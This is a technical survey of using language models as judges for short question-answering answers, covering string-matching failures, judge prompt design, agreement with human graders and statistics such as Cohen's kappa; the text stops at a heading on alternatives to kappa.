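# Language models as judges of short extractive answers: agreement with human graders and known biases

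## Why string matching misgrades short answers

Extractive question answering is the task of answering a question with a short span of a supplied text, such as a name, a date or a number. A typical item pairs a Wikipedia passage, which explains that water vapour condenses in the atmosphere and falls under gravity, with the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" The dataset stores "gravity" as the correct answer, called the reference answer or gold answer. The system under test is the QA model, and its output is the candidate answer.

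Grading a short answer means deciding whether the candidate answer is correct, given a reference answer. For years researchers used a program that compares the two strings, but this method marks many correct answers wrong. Researchers now often use language models instead, which raises the question of how far to trust the models' grades.

### The datasets

The precipitation item comes from *SQuAD*, by Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), a set of 107,785 questions that crowdworkers wrote about 536 Wikipedia articles, highlighting each answer in the text. Four later datasets keep the supplied text and make the reading harder:

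- *Quoref*, by Dasigi, Liu and colleagues (2019), has over 24,000 questions that turn on coreference, that is, on working out which person or thing a pronoun or description stands for.
- *DROP*, by Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019), has 96,567 questions that call for counting, sorting or arithmetic. Some answers are numbers or dates that the reader must compute, so they need not appear in the passage at all.
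- *HotpotQA*, by Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), has 113,000 questions that each need facts from several documents.
- 2WikiMultihopQA has 192,606 questions of the same many-step sort, which Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, generated from templates.

Much of the research on grading uses open-domain questions, which come with no passage, so the QA model has to search a large collection such as Wikipedia or answer from memory. In *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019) made open versions of five datasets, including Natural Questions, which collects questions from people looking something up. *TriviaQA*, by Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), has 95,000 question–answer pairs from trivia enthusiasts. The researchers gathered supporting documents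 afterwards and count an entity's Wikipedia aliases as correct.

Answers look alike with or without a supplied passage, but a passage limits which facts count and usually which words express them. Without one, the right answer may depend on when the question is asked or how much detail the asker wants, and a model may produce a name that no annotator thought of. For example, Natural Questions includes a question about Beijing's former name. The reference answer is "Peking", but "Jicheng", a much older name, is also right.

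### Exact match and token F1

Two scores have dominated the field. The standard script lower-cases both strings and removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the" before computing either score.

Exact match (EM) is 1 if the candidate then equals any of the references, and 0 otherwise.

Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words (tokens). It combines two fractions:

precision P = shared tokens / tokens in the candidate

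recall R = shared tokens / tokens in the reference

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a question has several references, the candidate's score is its highest F1 against any of them. A dataset's score is the average over its questions.

If the reference is "1909", the candidate "She was born in 1909" is correct, but its EM is 0 because the strings differ. Its F1 is only 0.33. The one token they share is one of the candidate's five tokens and the only token in the reference, so P = 1/5, R = 1 and F1 = 0.4/1.2.

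2WikiMultihopQA has an example of the opposite error, where a wrong answer scores well. One question asks for the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter, and the reference is "John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter". A model that stops at the father will answer "John Cecil, 6th Earl of Exeter". EM is correctly 0, but five of the six tokens match, so precision and recall are both 5/6 and F1 is 0.83.

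Errors like these occur in real data. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) collects real SQuAD answers that F1 misgrades. The table lists five of them with the two worked examples, in order of score.

| Reference | Candidate | F1 | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napoleon's | Napoleon | 0 | yes |
| 50–140 cm | 0.5–1.4 m | 0 | yes |
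| 1909 | She was born in 1909 | 0.33 | yes |
| infrequent rain | rain | 0.67 | no |
| secondary school teachers | secondary school | 0.80 | yes |
| John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter | John Cecil, 6th Earl of Exeter | 0.83 | no |
| NP is not equal to co-NP | P is not equal to NP | 0.83 | no |

No F1 cut-off sorts these rows correctly. When Bulian and colleagues tuned one on their training data, the best value was 0.2, which would accept both the 1909 sentence and the wrong earl. Part of the problem is that the formula leaves out the question. "Secondary school" is a complete answer only because the question was what types of teachers were retiring. The formula is also symmetric, so swapping the reference and candidate doesn't change the score, even though adding a useful detail to the reference is very different from dropping an essential one.

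Some patches fix particular kinds of error. In DROP, Dua and colleagues set F1 to 0 whenever the numbers in the two answers differ, which catches a wrong count in an otherwise matching phrase. This doesn't help with "P" against "NP", or with a correct answer written as a sentence.

Even people do poorly under these rules. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one crowdworker's answer to each SQuAD test question against the other workers' answers. These answers scored 77.0% on EM and 86.8% on F1. Most mismatches were over inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough".

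### What changed when models wrote sentences

Early QA models copied a span from the passage, so their answers had roughly the same form as the references. A generative language model writes its own answer, usually as a full sentence unless prompted otherwise, so its EM score is almost always zero. F1 falls as the answer gets longer. If a candidate of c tokens contains the whole of a reference of r tokens, F1 is 2r/(r + c), so a twenty-word sentence containing the correct one-word answer scores under 0.1.

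This effect varies by model, which makes it worse than a uniform penalty. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, ran several models on about a thousand DROP questions. Mixtral 8x7B scored 0.1% on EM, while the smaller Gemma 2 9B scored 40.4%. When a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, graded the same answers, it accepted 60.6% of Mixtral's and 70.0% of Gemma's. If those verdicts are even roughly right, most of the 40-point gap came from how the models phrased their answers. Even a percent sign can cause a mismatch, as in Ho and colleagues' example of a reference of "93.5" and a candidate of "93.5%".

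*Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) did the most to document the problem, but it is now dated, since its strongest QA model was InstructGPT, a 2022 model that OpenAI has since retired. The researchers drew 301 questions at random from the 3,610 in the open Natural Questions test set and put them to 12 QA models, which gave 1,490 distinct question–answer pairs. Two of the researchers graded every pair. They could use a search engine, but they did not know which model had produced an answer or whether it was the reference answer. They disagreed on 202 pairs (13.6%), and a third person settled those.

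| QA model | EM | F1 | Human grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples in the prompt | 12.6 | 27.5 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples in the prompt | 33.9 | 50.5 | 75.8 |
| DPR (copies spans from retrieved passages) | 45.9 | 52.3 | 58.8 |
| EMDR² (best under EM) | 53.2 | 62.6 | 73.1 |

All 12 models scored higher under human grading than under EM, by 24 points on average. The gains varied enough to change the models' ranking, which makes EM unreliable for comparing them. InstructGPT with examples went from second-last to first, while DPR, whose answers already looked like the references, gained least. Giving InstructGPT 64 sample questions with short answers raised its EM by 21 points but its human-graded accuracy by only about 4, so most of the EM improvement came from the model learning the expected answer style.

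Kamalloo and colleagues then sorted the 493 answers that people had accepted and EM had not. About half (50.3%) expressed the same meaning as the reference in different words, such as "ordinary citizens" for "citizens" or a full sentence instead of just "1995". Another 20.6% answered questions for which the dataset listed only some of the many acceptable answers. In 15.0%, the answer was more specific or less specific than the reference, such as "1960" for "July 4, 1960". The remaining 14% or so resulted from ambiguous questions and wrong references. Better matching can accept more paraphrases, but it will still reject correct answers when the reference is wrong.

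Hand-written patterns can prevent some of these errors. The same researchers tested them on CuratedTREC, an older dataset whose reference answers are regular expressions, each covering many spellings of an answer. Matching against these patterns preserved the ranking of most models but still underestimated accuracy by 9.9 points on average. A system from 2002 also scored higher than every modern one under pattern matching, and only human grading put InstructGPT above it, by 2 to 3 points.

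Other work from the same period points the same way. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) reports string-matching scores of 61.8 and 65.4 on Natural Questions for GPT-4 and Bing Chat, where human graders put both at roughly 80%. Nor has the difficulty gone away with newer models. In a small Portuguese study of 50 questions, Junqueira and Moreira (2026), in *The Inadequacy of Automatic Evaluation Metrics in Question Answering*, told four language models to reply in one short sentence. The Brazilian model Sabiá-3 ran long anyway. Human raters liked its fuller answers, while scores built on word overlap marked them down. (There the raters may have been the lenient party, since the model had ignored its instructions.)

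### Learned matchers

String matching remained in use despite these problems because it is instant, free and easy to check. *PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 14 papers from 2022 to 2024 that trained QA models, and 12 still used EM or F1. The obvious remedy was to train a small classifier on human verdicts and use it instead of string matching.

Bulian and colleagues built one such classifier, BEM (for "BERT matching"). They count a candidate answer as equivalent to the reference, even if the strings differ, when it conveys at least the information in the reference, leaves out nothing important and adds nothing misleading or superfluous. To get training data, they split SQuAD's training questions into five parts and had five models each answer the part it had not trained on. Human raters then judged the answers that did not match the reference, which gave 9,090 labelled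 examples.

The researchers used these to fine-tune BERT-Base, a 110-million-parameter language model that encodes text but does not generate it. The resulting model, BEM, takes the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer and outputs a score between 0 and 1. The candidate passes if it scores at least 0.5. The researchers left out the passage because including it slightly lowered accuracy. BEM agrees with human raters on SQuAD answers considerably more often than F1 does. But it was trained only on copied spans, and generative models often add details such as a middle name or a fuller date. In a small trial, the researchers found that BEM generally accepts answers with such details, whether or not anything supports them.

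PEDANTS, by Li and colleagues, is cheaper still and starts from the rulebooks of quiz competitions, whose organisers have spent decades settling disputes over answers. The team examined 200 cases where BEM and human raters disagreed and adapted the quiz rules into seven for written answers:

1. Well-known aliases are acceptable.
2. Dates and numbers must be exact unless the question asks for an approximation.
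3. An answer may give less detail if it keeps the essential information.
4. An answer may give more detail if nothing in it contradicts the question or the reference.
5. Shared words alone do not make two answers equivalent.
6. Irrelevant or inaccurate description makes an answer wrong.
7. A correct answer counts even if the reference list omits it.

One simple statistical classifier predicts which rule applies, and another predicts the type of question (who, when, where and so on). A logistic regression then combines those predictions with word frequencies, precision, recall and F1 to label the answer "correct" or "incorrect". The training data are BEM's 9,090 examples, which GPT-4 labelled with rules and question types, plus further examples that GPT-4 wrote from a handful of human-made ones. Answers with the same F1 can therefore get different verdicts. "Joseph Biden" for "Joe Biden" and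 "2021" for "Jan 20, 2021" both have an F1 of 0.5, but the first passes under the alias rule and the second fails under the date rule.

That date rule conflicts with the grading in Kamalloo and colleagues' study, where "1960" was an acceptable answer to a question about July 4, 1960. Both policies are defensible, but how well any grader, including a language model, agrees with humans depends on what the humans were told to accept.

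PEDANTS grades 10,000 answers in about a minute on an ordinary processor and takes up 5 megabytes. GPT-4 needed 140 minutes and about $120 for the same job in 2024. Because PEDANTS is so small, its vocabulary is limited. When an answer uses a word missing from its training vocabulary, such as "chilly" in place of "cold", it falls back on little more than token overlap. Matchers like BEM cover more vocabulary but can confuse words that occur in similar contexts, like "king" and "queen" or "left" and "right". Accepting "Jicheng" for "Peking" also requires some knowledge of Chinese history.

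A judge is a language model prompted with a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer. It returns a verdict on the candidate, usually "correct" or "incorrect". It needs no training on graded answers, and it can use its parametric knowledge (what is stored in its weights) as well as the text in the prompt.

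## How a judge grades a short answer

To grade one answer, a program fills in a template called the judge prompt with the question, the reference answer, and the QA model's answer. It sends the prompt to the judge and converts the reply into a 1 or a 0. Small changes to the prompt can shift a QA model's score by several points.

### One grading call

Ho and colleagues publish a fairly typical prompt. It opens by telling the model that it is an expert in question-answering systems and that its job is to compare a predicted answer with the gold answer and the question. After that come:

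1. Two label definitions. "Correct" means that the candidate matches the reference or is a valid alternative, such as another way of writing a name. "Incorrect" means that it is wrong or does not fit the reference.
2. A tie-breaker. If the case is unclear, the passage decides.
3. An output format. The judge must put its label between a pair of answer tags.
4. Six worked examples, each with a question, a reference, a candidate and the right label. They leave out the passages to save space.
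5. The item to grade, this time with its passage.

One worked example is a question about the nationality of the performer of the song "Daddy, Come Home". The reference is "United States" and the candidate is "American". The two share no words, so EM and F1 are both 0. If this pair were a new item, the judge would have to use the fact that the question is about nationality to accept "American" as a valid alternative to "United States". It would then write "CORRECT" between the tags, and the program would find the tags and record a 1.

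Other examples include a harmless addition ("princess Constance of Antioch" for "Constance of Antioch") and a clear error (a birthday in September 1934 when the reference answer is November 1946).

The last step is to extract the label from the judge's reply. *MSQA* (2026), a multilingual set of factual questions, has the judge put a 0 or 1 on the first line, and other prompts ask for a single letter. Sometimes the reply contains no readable label. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) counts such cases as "not attempted", which records a failure of the judge as if the QA model had declined to answer. Reporting unreadable replies separately would avoid this.

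Answers with a known grade can test the whole grading procedure. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, submits three controls for each case: the reference solution, the reference solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. The same method would work for short answers.

### What the instruction leaves open

"Valid alternative" leaves a lot to the judge's discretion, and prompts with explicit rules differ on what to accept. Suppose the question is who developed general relativity and the candidate answer is "Albert Einstein, who was born in 1880". The name is right, but Einstein was born in 1879. This answer passes under the MSQA prompt, which allows extra information as long as the core answer is correct. It fails under the prompt in *Cortex* (2026), which rejects any answer that adds a false claim.

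*Judging the Judges* (2024) gives usable grading rules, although the researchers wrote them for human graders. An answer of "December" is incorrect if the reference is "December 20". "December 20, in Paris" is correct as long as the added detail is not wrong, and chatty phrasing doesn't affect the grade.

Numeric answers need a separate rule. OpenAI's SimpleQA grader originally required a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference. If the reference was 120k, answers of 115k and 124k passed and 113k failed. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) dropped that instruction and wrote an acceptable range into each numeric reference, so the judge only has to check whether the answer falls within it.

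### Two labels or three

When a judge can only mark answers correct or incorrect, a refusal counts as incorrect. One of the models that Ho and colleagues tested replied that the text did not mention where Amun-Her-Khepeshef's mother was buried. The reference answer was "QV66", and both the human grader and the judge marked the reply incorrect. This is reasonable in a reading test, where the passage normally contains the answer. When a model answers from memory, declining may be better than guessing, but the two labels do not distinguish a refusal from a wrong guess.

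In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, which has a third grading label, "not attempted". They wanted to reward a model for answering as many questions as it can while skipping those it is unsure of. The judge in OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* is a prompted ChatGPT model that receives the candidate answer and the reference answer.

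*HalluLens* (2025) describes three scores calculated from the labels: the share of all questions answered correctly, the share of attempted questions answered correctly, and the harmonic mean of the two, called the F-score. Suppose model A attempts all of 100 questions and gets 50 right, while model B attempts 60 and gets 45 right. Two-label grading puts A ahead, 50% to 45%. But B got 75% of its attempts right, so it has the higher F-score, 56% to 50%.

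Hedging does not by itself make an answer "not attempted". In the SimpleQA grader's worked examples, which *SealQA* (2025) reprints, "most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" is graded correct for a question about Barack Obama's children. Wrong answers are graded incorrect even when they are hedged.

Papers differ on which answers count as "not attempted". The Cortex prompt also uses this grade for answers too vague to make a factual claim, while *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) counts even a random guess as an attempt. The answer "somewhere in Europe" for a town's location would probably be "not attempted" under the first and "incorrect" under the second. This makes accuracy on attempted questions hard to compare between papers that use different prompts.

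Another option is to keep two labels and change what they mean for questions that have no answer. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026), the judge grades answers to answerable questions against the reference, but on unanswerable questions it checks only whether the model abstained. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) similarly counts asking for clarification as correct on deliberately ambiguous questions and committing to an answer as incorrect.

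### Does the prompt matter?

Ho and colleagues tested five versions of their prompt on three judges. The table gives the average correlation between the judge's labels and human labels on 1,288 answers (1 would be a perfect match).

| Prompt | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (six examples, with passage) | 0.653 | 0.750 | 0.847 |
| Two examples | 0.667 | 0.742 | 0.850 |
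| No examples | 0.795 | 0.819 | 0.877 |
| No passage | 0.762 | 0.820 | 0.909 |
| Different wording | 0.702 | 0.765 | 0.854 |

All three judges did better when either the examples or the passage was removed. The researchers suspect the extra text is unnecessary because comparing two short strings is simple. They recommend removing both, though the table has no run that does so.

They also conclude that phrasing and set-up have minimal impact, citing variances of 0.0037 for Mistral, 0.0014 for Llama and 0.0007 for Qwen. For Qwen this is fair as far as wording goes, since the reworded prompt changed its correlation by only 0.007. The conclusion is hard to accept for Mistral, whose correlation ranged from 0.653 to 0.795, a wider gap than the one between Llama and Qwen on the original prompt. The variance looks small because it is in squared units. Rewording alone changed Mistral's correlation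 by 0.049. With no examples, Mistral scored higher than Llama, a model ten times its size, did on the original prompt. The experiment also included only one rewording, which is weak evidence that wording in general doesn't matter.

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, found that GPT-4, a strong judge, was just as sensitive to its prompt. They measured its agreement with human graders on Natural Questions using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect agreement). Without examples in the prompt, kappa was 0.518. Adding examples raised it to 0.627, the opposite of what Ho and colleagues found. Presenting the same examples as chat turns lowered it to 0.561.

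The most effective change was telling GPT-4 not to "overthink" and not to worry about whether the answer was true in the outside world, which raised kappa to 0.725. The researchers guess that GPT-4 had been using background knowledge when it only had to compare the candidate with the reference. The same instruction barely helped Claude 3 Haiku, slightly hurt Command R and badly hurt GPT-3.5, so a prompt tuned on one judge may not suit another.

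These models are all old, and newer ones may well be steadier. But a researcher who changes the judge or the prompt needs to check the judge's grades against human labels again.

### Exact match first, judge second

Ho and colleagues accept every answer that passes exact match and send only the rest to the judge, since there is little need for a model to confirm an answer that already equals the reference. This avoids 61% of the judge calls for Llama 3.1 70B on Quoref, but very few for Mixtral on DROP, where almost no answers pass exact match.

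The shortcut hardly changes the results for seven of the eight QA models. The researchers also ran the judges on all the answers, and these models' two scores never differ by more than 0.6 points on any dataset. The eighth, Mixtral, scores up to 3.6 points higher when the judge grades everything. If the judge's other verdicts stay the same, accepting every EM match can't lower a score, so some of Mixtral's other answers must have been graded differently in the two runs. The paper doesn't explain why.

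Other evidence suggests that a match with the reference is safe to accept. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a judge that compared 624 answers with their references wrongly accepted only 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. Rejected answers therefore need a second review or a grader that checks facts independently.

The first stage needs a strict test. Verga and colleagues used a looser form of exact match (EM) that passes any response containing the reference string, which would accept "Paris, not London" when the reference is "London". Even strict EM can occasionally accept a wrong answer, because the standard script deletes punctuation and so turns "1.5" into "15".

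### Written reasoning and repeated votes

Kamalloo, Upadhyay and Lin (2024), in *Towards Robust QA Evaluation via Open LLMs*, combined written explanations with majority voting to make small open models usable as judges. Their prompt instructs the judge to use its own knowledge as well as the reference, write an explanation, and then answer "yes" or "no" on a new line. A program collects three such replies and takes the majority answer.

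One example asks who lived in Jamestown before the English arrived. The dataset's reference answer is "Uninhabited", which is inaccurate, and the candidate answer is "Virginia Algonquians". All three explanations correctly state that Algonquians lived in the area. Two end in "yes", but the third ends in "no" because the candidate contradicts the reference. The majority vote is "yes", so the candidate passes.

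To see how much each part contributed, the researchers had Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, grade the 12 QA models from the earlier Natural Questions study. They compared its ranking with the human ranking using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical.

| Set-up | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| One reply, no reasoning | 0.816 |
| Three replies, no reasoning | 0.865 |
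| One reply, with reasoning | 0.874 |
| Three replies, with reasoning | 0.930 |
| Nine replies, with reasoning | 0.938 |

Reasoning and voting both seem to help, but using nine replies instead of three triples the work and adds very little. The versions without reasoning also had no worked examples, so the examples may account for some of the improvement attributed to reasoning. With only 12 models to rank, a few swapped places can also shift the correlation noticeably. The researchers did not use voting with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, whose results they considered good enough without it.

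### Panels of judges

Asking one model three times evens out its random errors but not its consistent ones. Verga and colleagues, at the AI company Cohere, instead took a majority vote among three small models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The table shows each judge's kappa with human graders.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
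| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets for between a seventh and an eighth of the price. But GPT-4 was a weak baseline, since a better instruction would have raised its score to 0.725 on Natural Questions. The panel scored 0.014 and 0.004 higher than its best member on two datasets and 0.006 lower on the third. Its main benefit is that users don't have to know in advance which judge will be best.

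How much a panel can gain depends on whether its members make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, at least two are wrong together only 2.8% of the time. Real judges are far from independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that one judge made when grading health answers against a rubric. Three other language models gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about double the 27.5% expected by chance. Across the paper's grading tasks, the three models' combined verdict never beat the best single judge and trailed it by up to 12.8 points, though the researchers picked that judge after seeing the results, which biases the comparison in its favor. Panels may do better on short answers, which are easier to grade than rubric tasks, but the gains in Verga and colleagues' table are small.

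Researchers can also check a single judge by comparing its grades with those of other judges. Xie and colleagues found that three judges agreed on 89.4% of answers, and then used GPT-4o-mini alone by default.

### Judging without a reference

All of these designs give the judge the reference answer. When no reference exists, the judge must grade from the question and candidate answer alone. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, studied this situation in three languages. They first tested the judges' knowledge of the task, then varied whether the prompt included the reference and where it appeared. Without the reference, the judges tended to accept wrong answers. Adding it reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and a comparison with a sample of human labels showed that the changes were generally improvements.

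One explanation is that a judge without a reference has to solve the question itself. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) turns this into a simple model. Let c be the probability that the judge would answer the question correctly, and let k be the number of possible answers. If the judge accepts only candidates that match its own answer, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong answers, then

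probability of accepting a correct candidate = c

probability of accepting a wrong candidate = (1 − c) / (k − 1)

With four options and c = 0.7, the judge accepts 70% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones. In free text the number of options, k, is practically unlimited, so the judge accepts almost no wrong candidates. Such a judge would be too strict, whereas Chalamalasetti and Vajjala found judges too lenient.

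Language-model judges can both accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested them on numerical questions about perovskite solar cells whose answers were computed from research data.

| Judge | Reference given? | Kappa | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | no | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% |
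| Qwen3-14B | yes | 0.673 | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | no | 0.087 | 45.7% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 0.621 | 17.0% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | no | 0.112 | 58.0% | 22.4% |

Without a reference, Claude Opus looks roughly like the judge in the model, mostly rejecting answers it could not confirm. The two Qwen models were close to guessing without a reference, but when given one, both agreed with the computed answers better than Opus did without one. This test is extreme because no model could be expected to remember these statistics.

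The generous errors suggest that judges often grade an answer by how plausible it looks instead of working out the correct answer themselves. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found similar leniency when 12 judges rated open-ended responses. Scores bunched near the top of the scale because most responses look good in isolation. A judge may also share the QA model's misconception, in which case its mistakes are concentrated on the questions that misconception affects.

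In extractive question answering, the passage can partly make up for a missing reference. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested a judge with and without each on 500 pairs, using balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on correct and wrong answers (0.5 is guessing). The judge scored 0.645 with neither, 0.852 with the supporting text and 0.919 with the reference. With both, it scored about 0.90, slightly below the reference alone. Ho and colleagues' judges also did better without the passage. The reference had an advantage partly because the correct answers in this test simply repeated it.

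A reference answer also narrows the gap between weak and strong judges. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested 14 fast "decision models" on JudgeBench, a set of judging problems. When given a reference, 11 of them did not differ significantly from the much larger Claude Opus. But on instruction-following tasks with many acceptable responses, the reference lowered one small judge's accuracy to 28%, compared with 50% when it used a checklist.

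Chalamalasetti and Vajjala recommend that anyone who has to work without references first write some for a sample of the questions, then compare the judge's verdicts with and without the references.

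## How agreement between judge and human is measured

Researchers test a judge by having people grade a sample of answers and comparing their grades with the judge's. The result depends on the human graders' instructions, the statistic the researchers chose and the answers in the sample.

### The human labels

Some guidelines tell graders to compare the candidate with the reference. Ho and colleagues graded the answers themselves, using the passage and nearly the same definitions of "correct" and "incorrect" as in the judge's prompt. In *Judging the Judges*, graders marked answers as a teacher would mark an exam and could label hard cases "maybe correct" or "maybe incorrect" for later review.

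Under other guidelines, graders judge whether the answer is true, as in the study by Kamalloo and colleagues. This can give quite different labels from grading against the references. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* regraded answers from EVOUNA, a dataset whose labels follow the references. The paper's graders, like those in Kamalloo's study, looked up the facts without seeing the references. It estimated that about 30% of the answers marked incorrect in EVOUNA were factually right. A judge that follows the references faithfully will look too strict when compared with labels based on the facts.

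Studies also differ in how many people grade each answer. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) hired three experts to grade each answer and required them to reach 80% accuracy in a 350-task pilot first.

| Study | Graders per answer | How disputes ended | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 1 | discussion of unclear cases | not measured |
| Kamalloo and colleagues | 2 | third person decided | kappa 0.73 |
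| *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* | 2 | third person decided | kappa 0.74 |
| Han and colleagues | 3 | average of the three scores | kappa 0.80 |
| *Judging the Judges* | 3 for 1,200 answers, then 1 | majority vote | 98.5% (each person against the majority) |

Human graders seem to agree less when they check facts than when they compare an answer with a reference. The datasets also differ, so the grading guideline may not be the only cause. Kamalloo and colleagues traced most of the disagreements in their study to questions with subjective or time-dependent answers.

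The benchmark for a judge's agreement with a human grader is how often human graders agree with each other, because a judge and a human can disagree when neither is wrong or when the human is. If two careful people give the same verdict on 90% of answers, a judge that matches one of them on 90% is doing about as well as a person. When only one person grades each answer, as in Ho and colleagues' study, this benchmark is missing, and readers can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the judge's errors.

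*BLUEX v2* (2026), a set of Brazilian university entrance questions, treats its human–human kappa of 0.82 as the practical ceiling for a judge, but a judge can agree with human graders more than they agree with each other. If each grader is wrong on 10% of answers, independently of the others, two graders will agree on 82% of answers, while a perfect judge will agree with either of them on 90%.

Human graders and the judge should also be compared with the majority in the same way. *Judging the Judges* compares each person with a majority that includes that person's own vote, whereas the judge has no vote. At a 10% error rate, a panel member matches the majority on 91% of answers, but an equally accurate grader outside the panel does so on only 88%. The effect was tiny in that study, where people hardly ever disagreed, but it grows as disagreements become more common.

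### The two-by-two table

Every measure for yes/no verdicts comes from four counts. In this example people have graded 100 answers and found 70 correct.

| | Human: correct | Human: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | a = 66 | b = 6 | 72 |
| Judge rejects | c = 4 | d = 24 | 28 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | n = 100 |

The simplest measures are shares of these counts:

percent agreement = (a + d) / n = 90%

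lenient error = b / (b + d) = 6/30 = 20%

strict error = c / (a + c) = 4/70 = 5.7%

Percent agreement can flatter a judge. A program that accepted every answer unread would score 70% here. Several coefficients therefore subtract the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance-corrected measures differ in how they define chance agreement. Cohen's kappa defines it as the agreement expected if each grader assigned labels at random but kept their own acceptance rate. When the judge accepts 72% of answers and the human 70%, chance agreement is 0.72 × 0.70 + 0.28 × 0.30 = 0.588. With observed agreement of 0.90, kappa is (0.90 − 0.588)/(1 − 0.588) = 0.76.

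Scott's pi assumes that both graders accept answers at the same rate, the average of their two rates. Here that average is 71%, so chance agreement is 0.71² + 0.29² = 0.588, and pi is also 0.76. Fleiss' kappa extends pi to more than two graders. Krippendorff's alpha also allows more than two graders, as well as missing labels and graded scores.

Other researchers report Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, on yes/no labels. Ho and colleagues do so, as does *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on a European language model. Pearson's r is the covariance of two variables divided by the product of their standard deviations. Write each verdict as 1 or 0, and let p and q be the shares of answers that the human and the judge accept. The product of the two labels is 1 only when both accept, so the covariance is a/n − pq, which simplifies to (ad − bc)/n². The standard deviations are √(p(1 −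 p)) and √(q(1 − q)). Put together, this gives

r = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

This is the phi coefficient, an older measure of association for two-by-two tables. In the example it is 1,560/2,058 = 0.76. Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations (with the usual correction for ties) also reduce to phi on yes/no labels, so all three have the same value when a paper reports them together.

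Kappa has the same core as phi:

kappa = 2(ad − bc) / [(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)]

Phi and kappa are equal when judge and human accept the same number of answers. Otherwise kappa is closer to zero than phi, and pi is lower still. For example, a lenient judge that accepts all of 50 correct answers and 30 of 50 wrong ones has a phi of 0.50, a kappa of 0.40 and a pi of 0.34.

*Judging the Judges* switched from kappa to pi in a revision for this reason. Kappa's chance term absorbs part of the difference in acceptance rates, and that difference is one of the things a judge's score ought to reflect. For a judge whose acceptance rate is close to the human one, the choice hardly matters. (One appendix of the paper actually prints kappa's chance term in its formula for pi.)

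### When most answers are correct

Suppose the same judge grades 1,000 answers from a stronger QA model, 950 of which are correct. It accepts 896 of the correct answers and 10 of the 50 wrong ones. Its error rates are almost the same as before, but the other measures have changed.

| Measure | 100 answers, 70% correct | 1,000 answers, 95% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Strict error | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| Lenient error | 20% | 20% |
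| Percent agreement | 90.0% | 93.6% |
| Chance agreement under kappa | 0.588 | 0.865 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Scott's pi | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Phi (Pearson's r) | 0.76 | 0.56 |

Percent agreement rises because this judge is better at recognising correct answers than wrong ones, and a higher proportion of the answers in the larger sample are correct. Kappa falls because chance agreement rises faster than percent agreement. Two graders who each accept over 90% of answers at random will agree most of the time, which leaves little room for agreement above chance.

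With 100 answers, the judge rejected 28 and was correct on 24 of them. With 1,000 answers, it rejected 94 and was correct on only 40, so more than half of its rejections were mistakes. A program that accepted every answer would agree with the humans on 95% of the 1,000, more than the judge does, though its kappa would be 0.

Fixed verbal labels for kappa are therefore risky. A widely used scale by Landis and Koch (1977) calls 0.61–0.80 "substantial" and 0.41–0.60 "moderate". This judge would drop from "substantial" to "moderate" just because the QA model improved. The same effect occurs with human graders. In *CLEV* (2025), kappa between human graders was lower on FreshQA than on the other datasets, even though they agreed on 98.0% of one model's answers and 99.3% of another's.

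#### Alternatives to kappa

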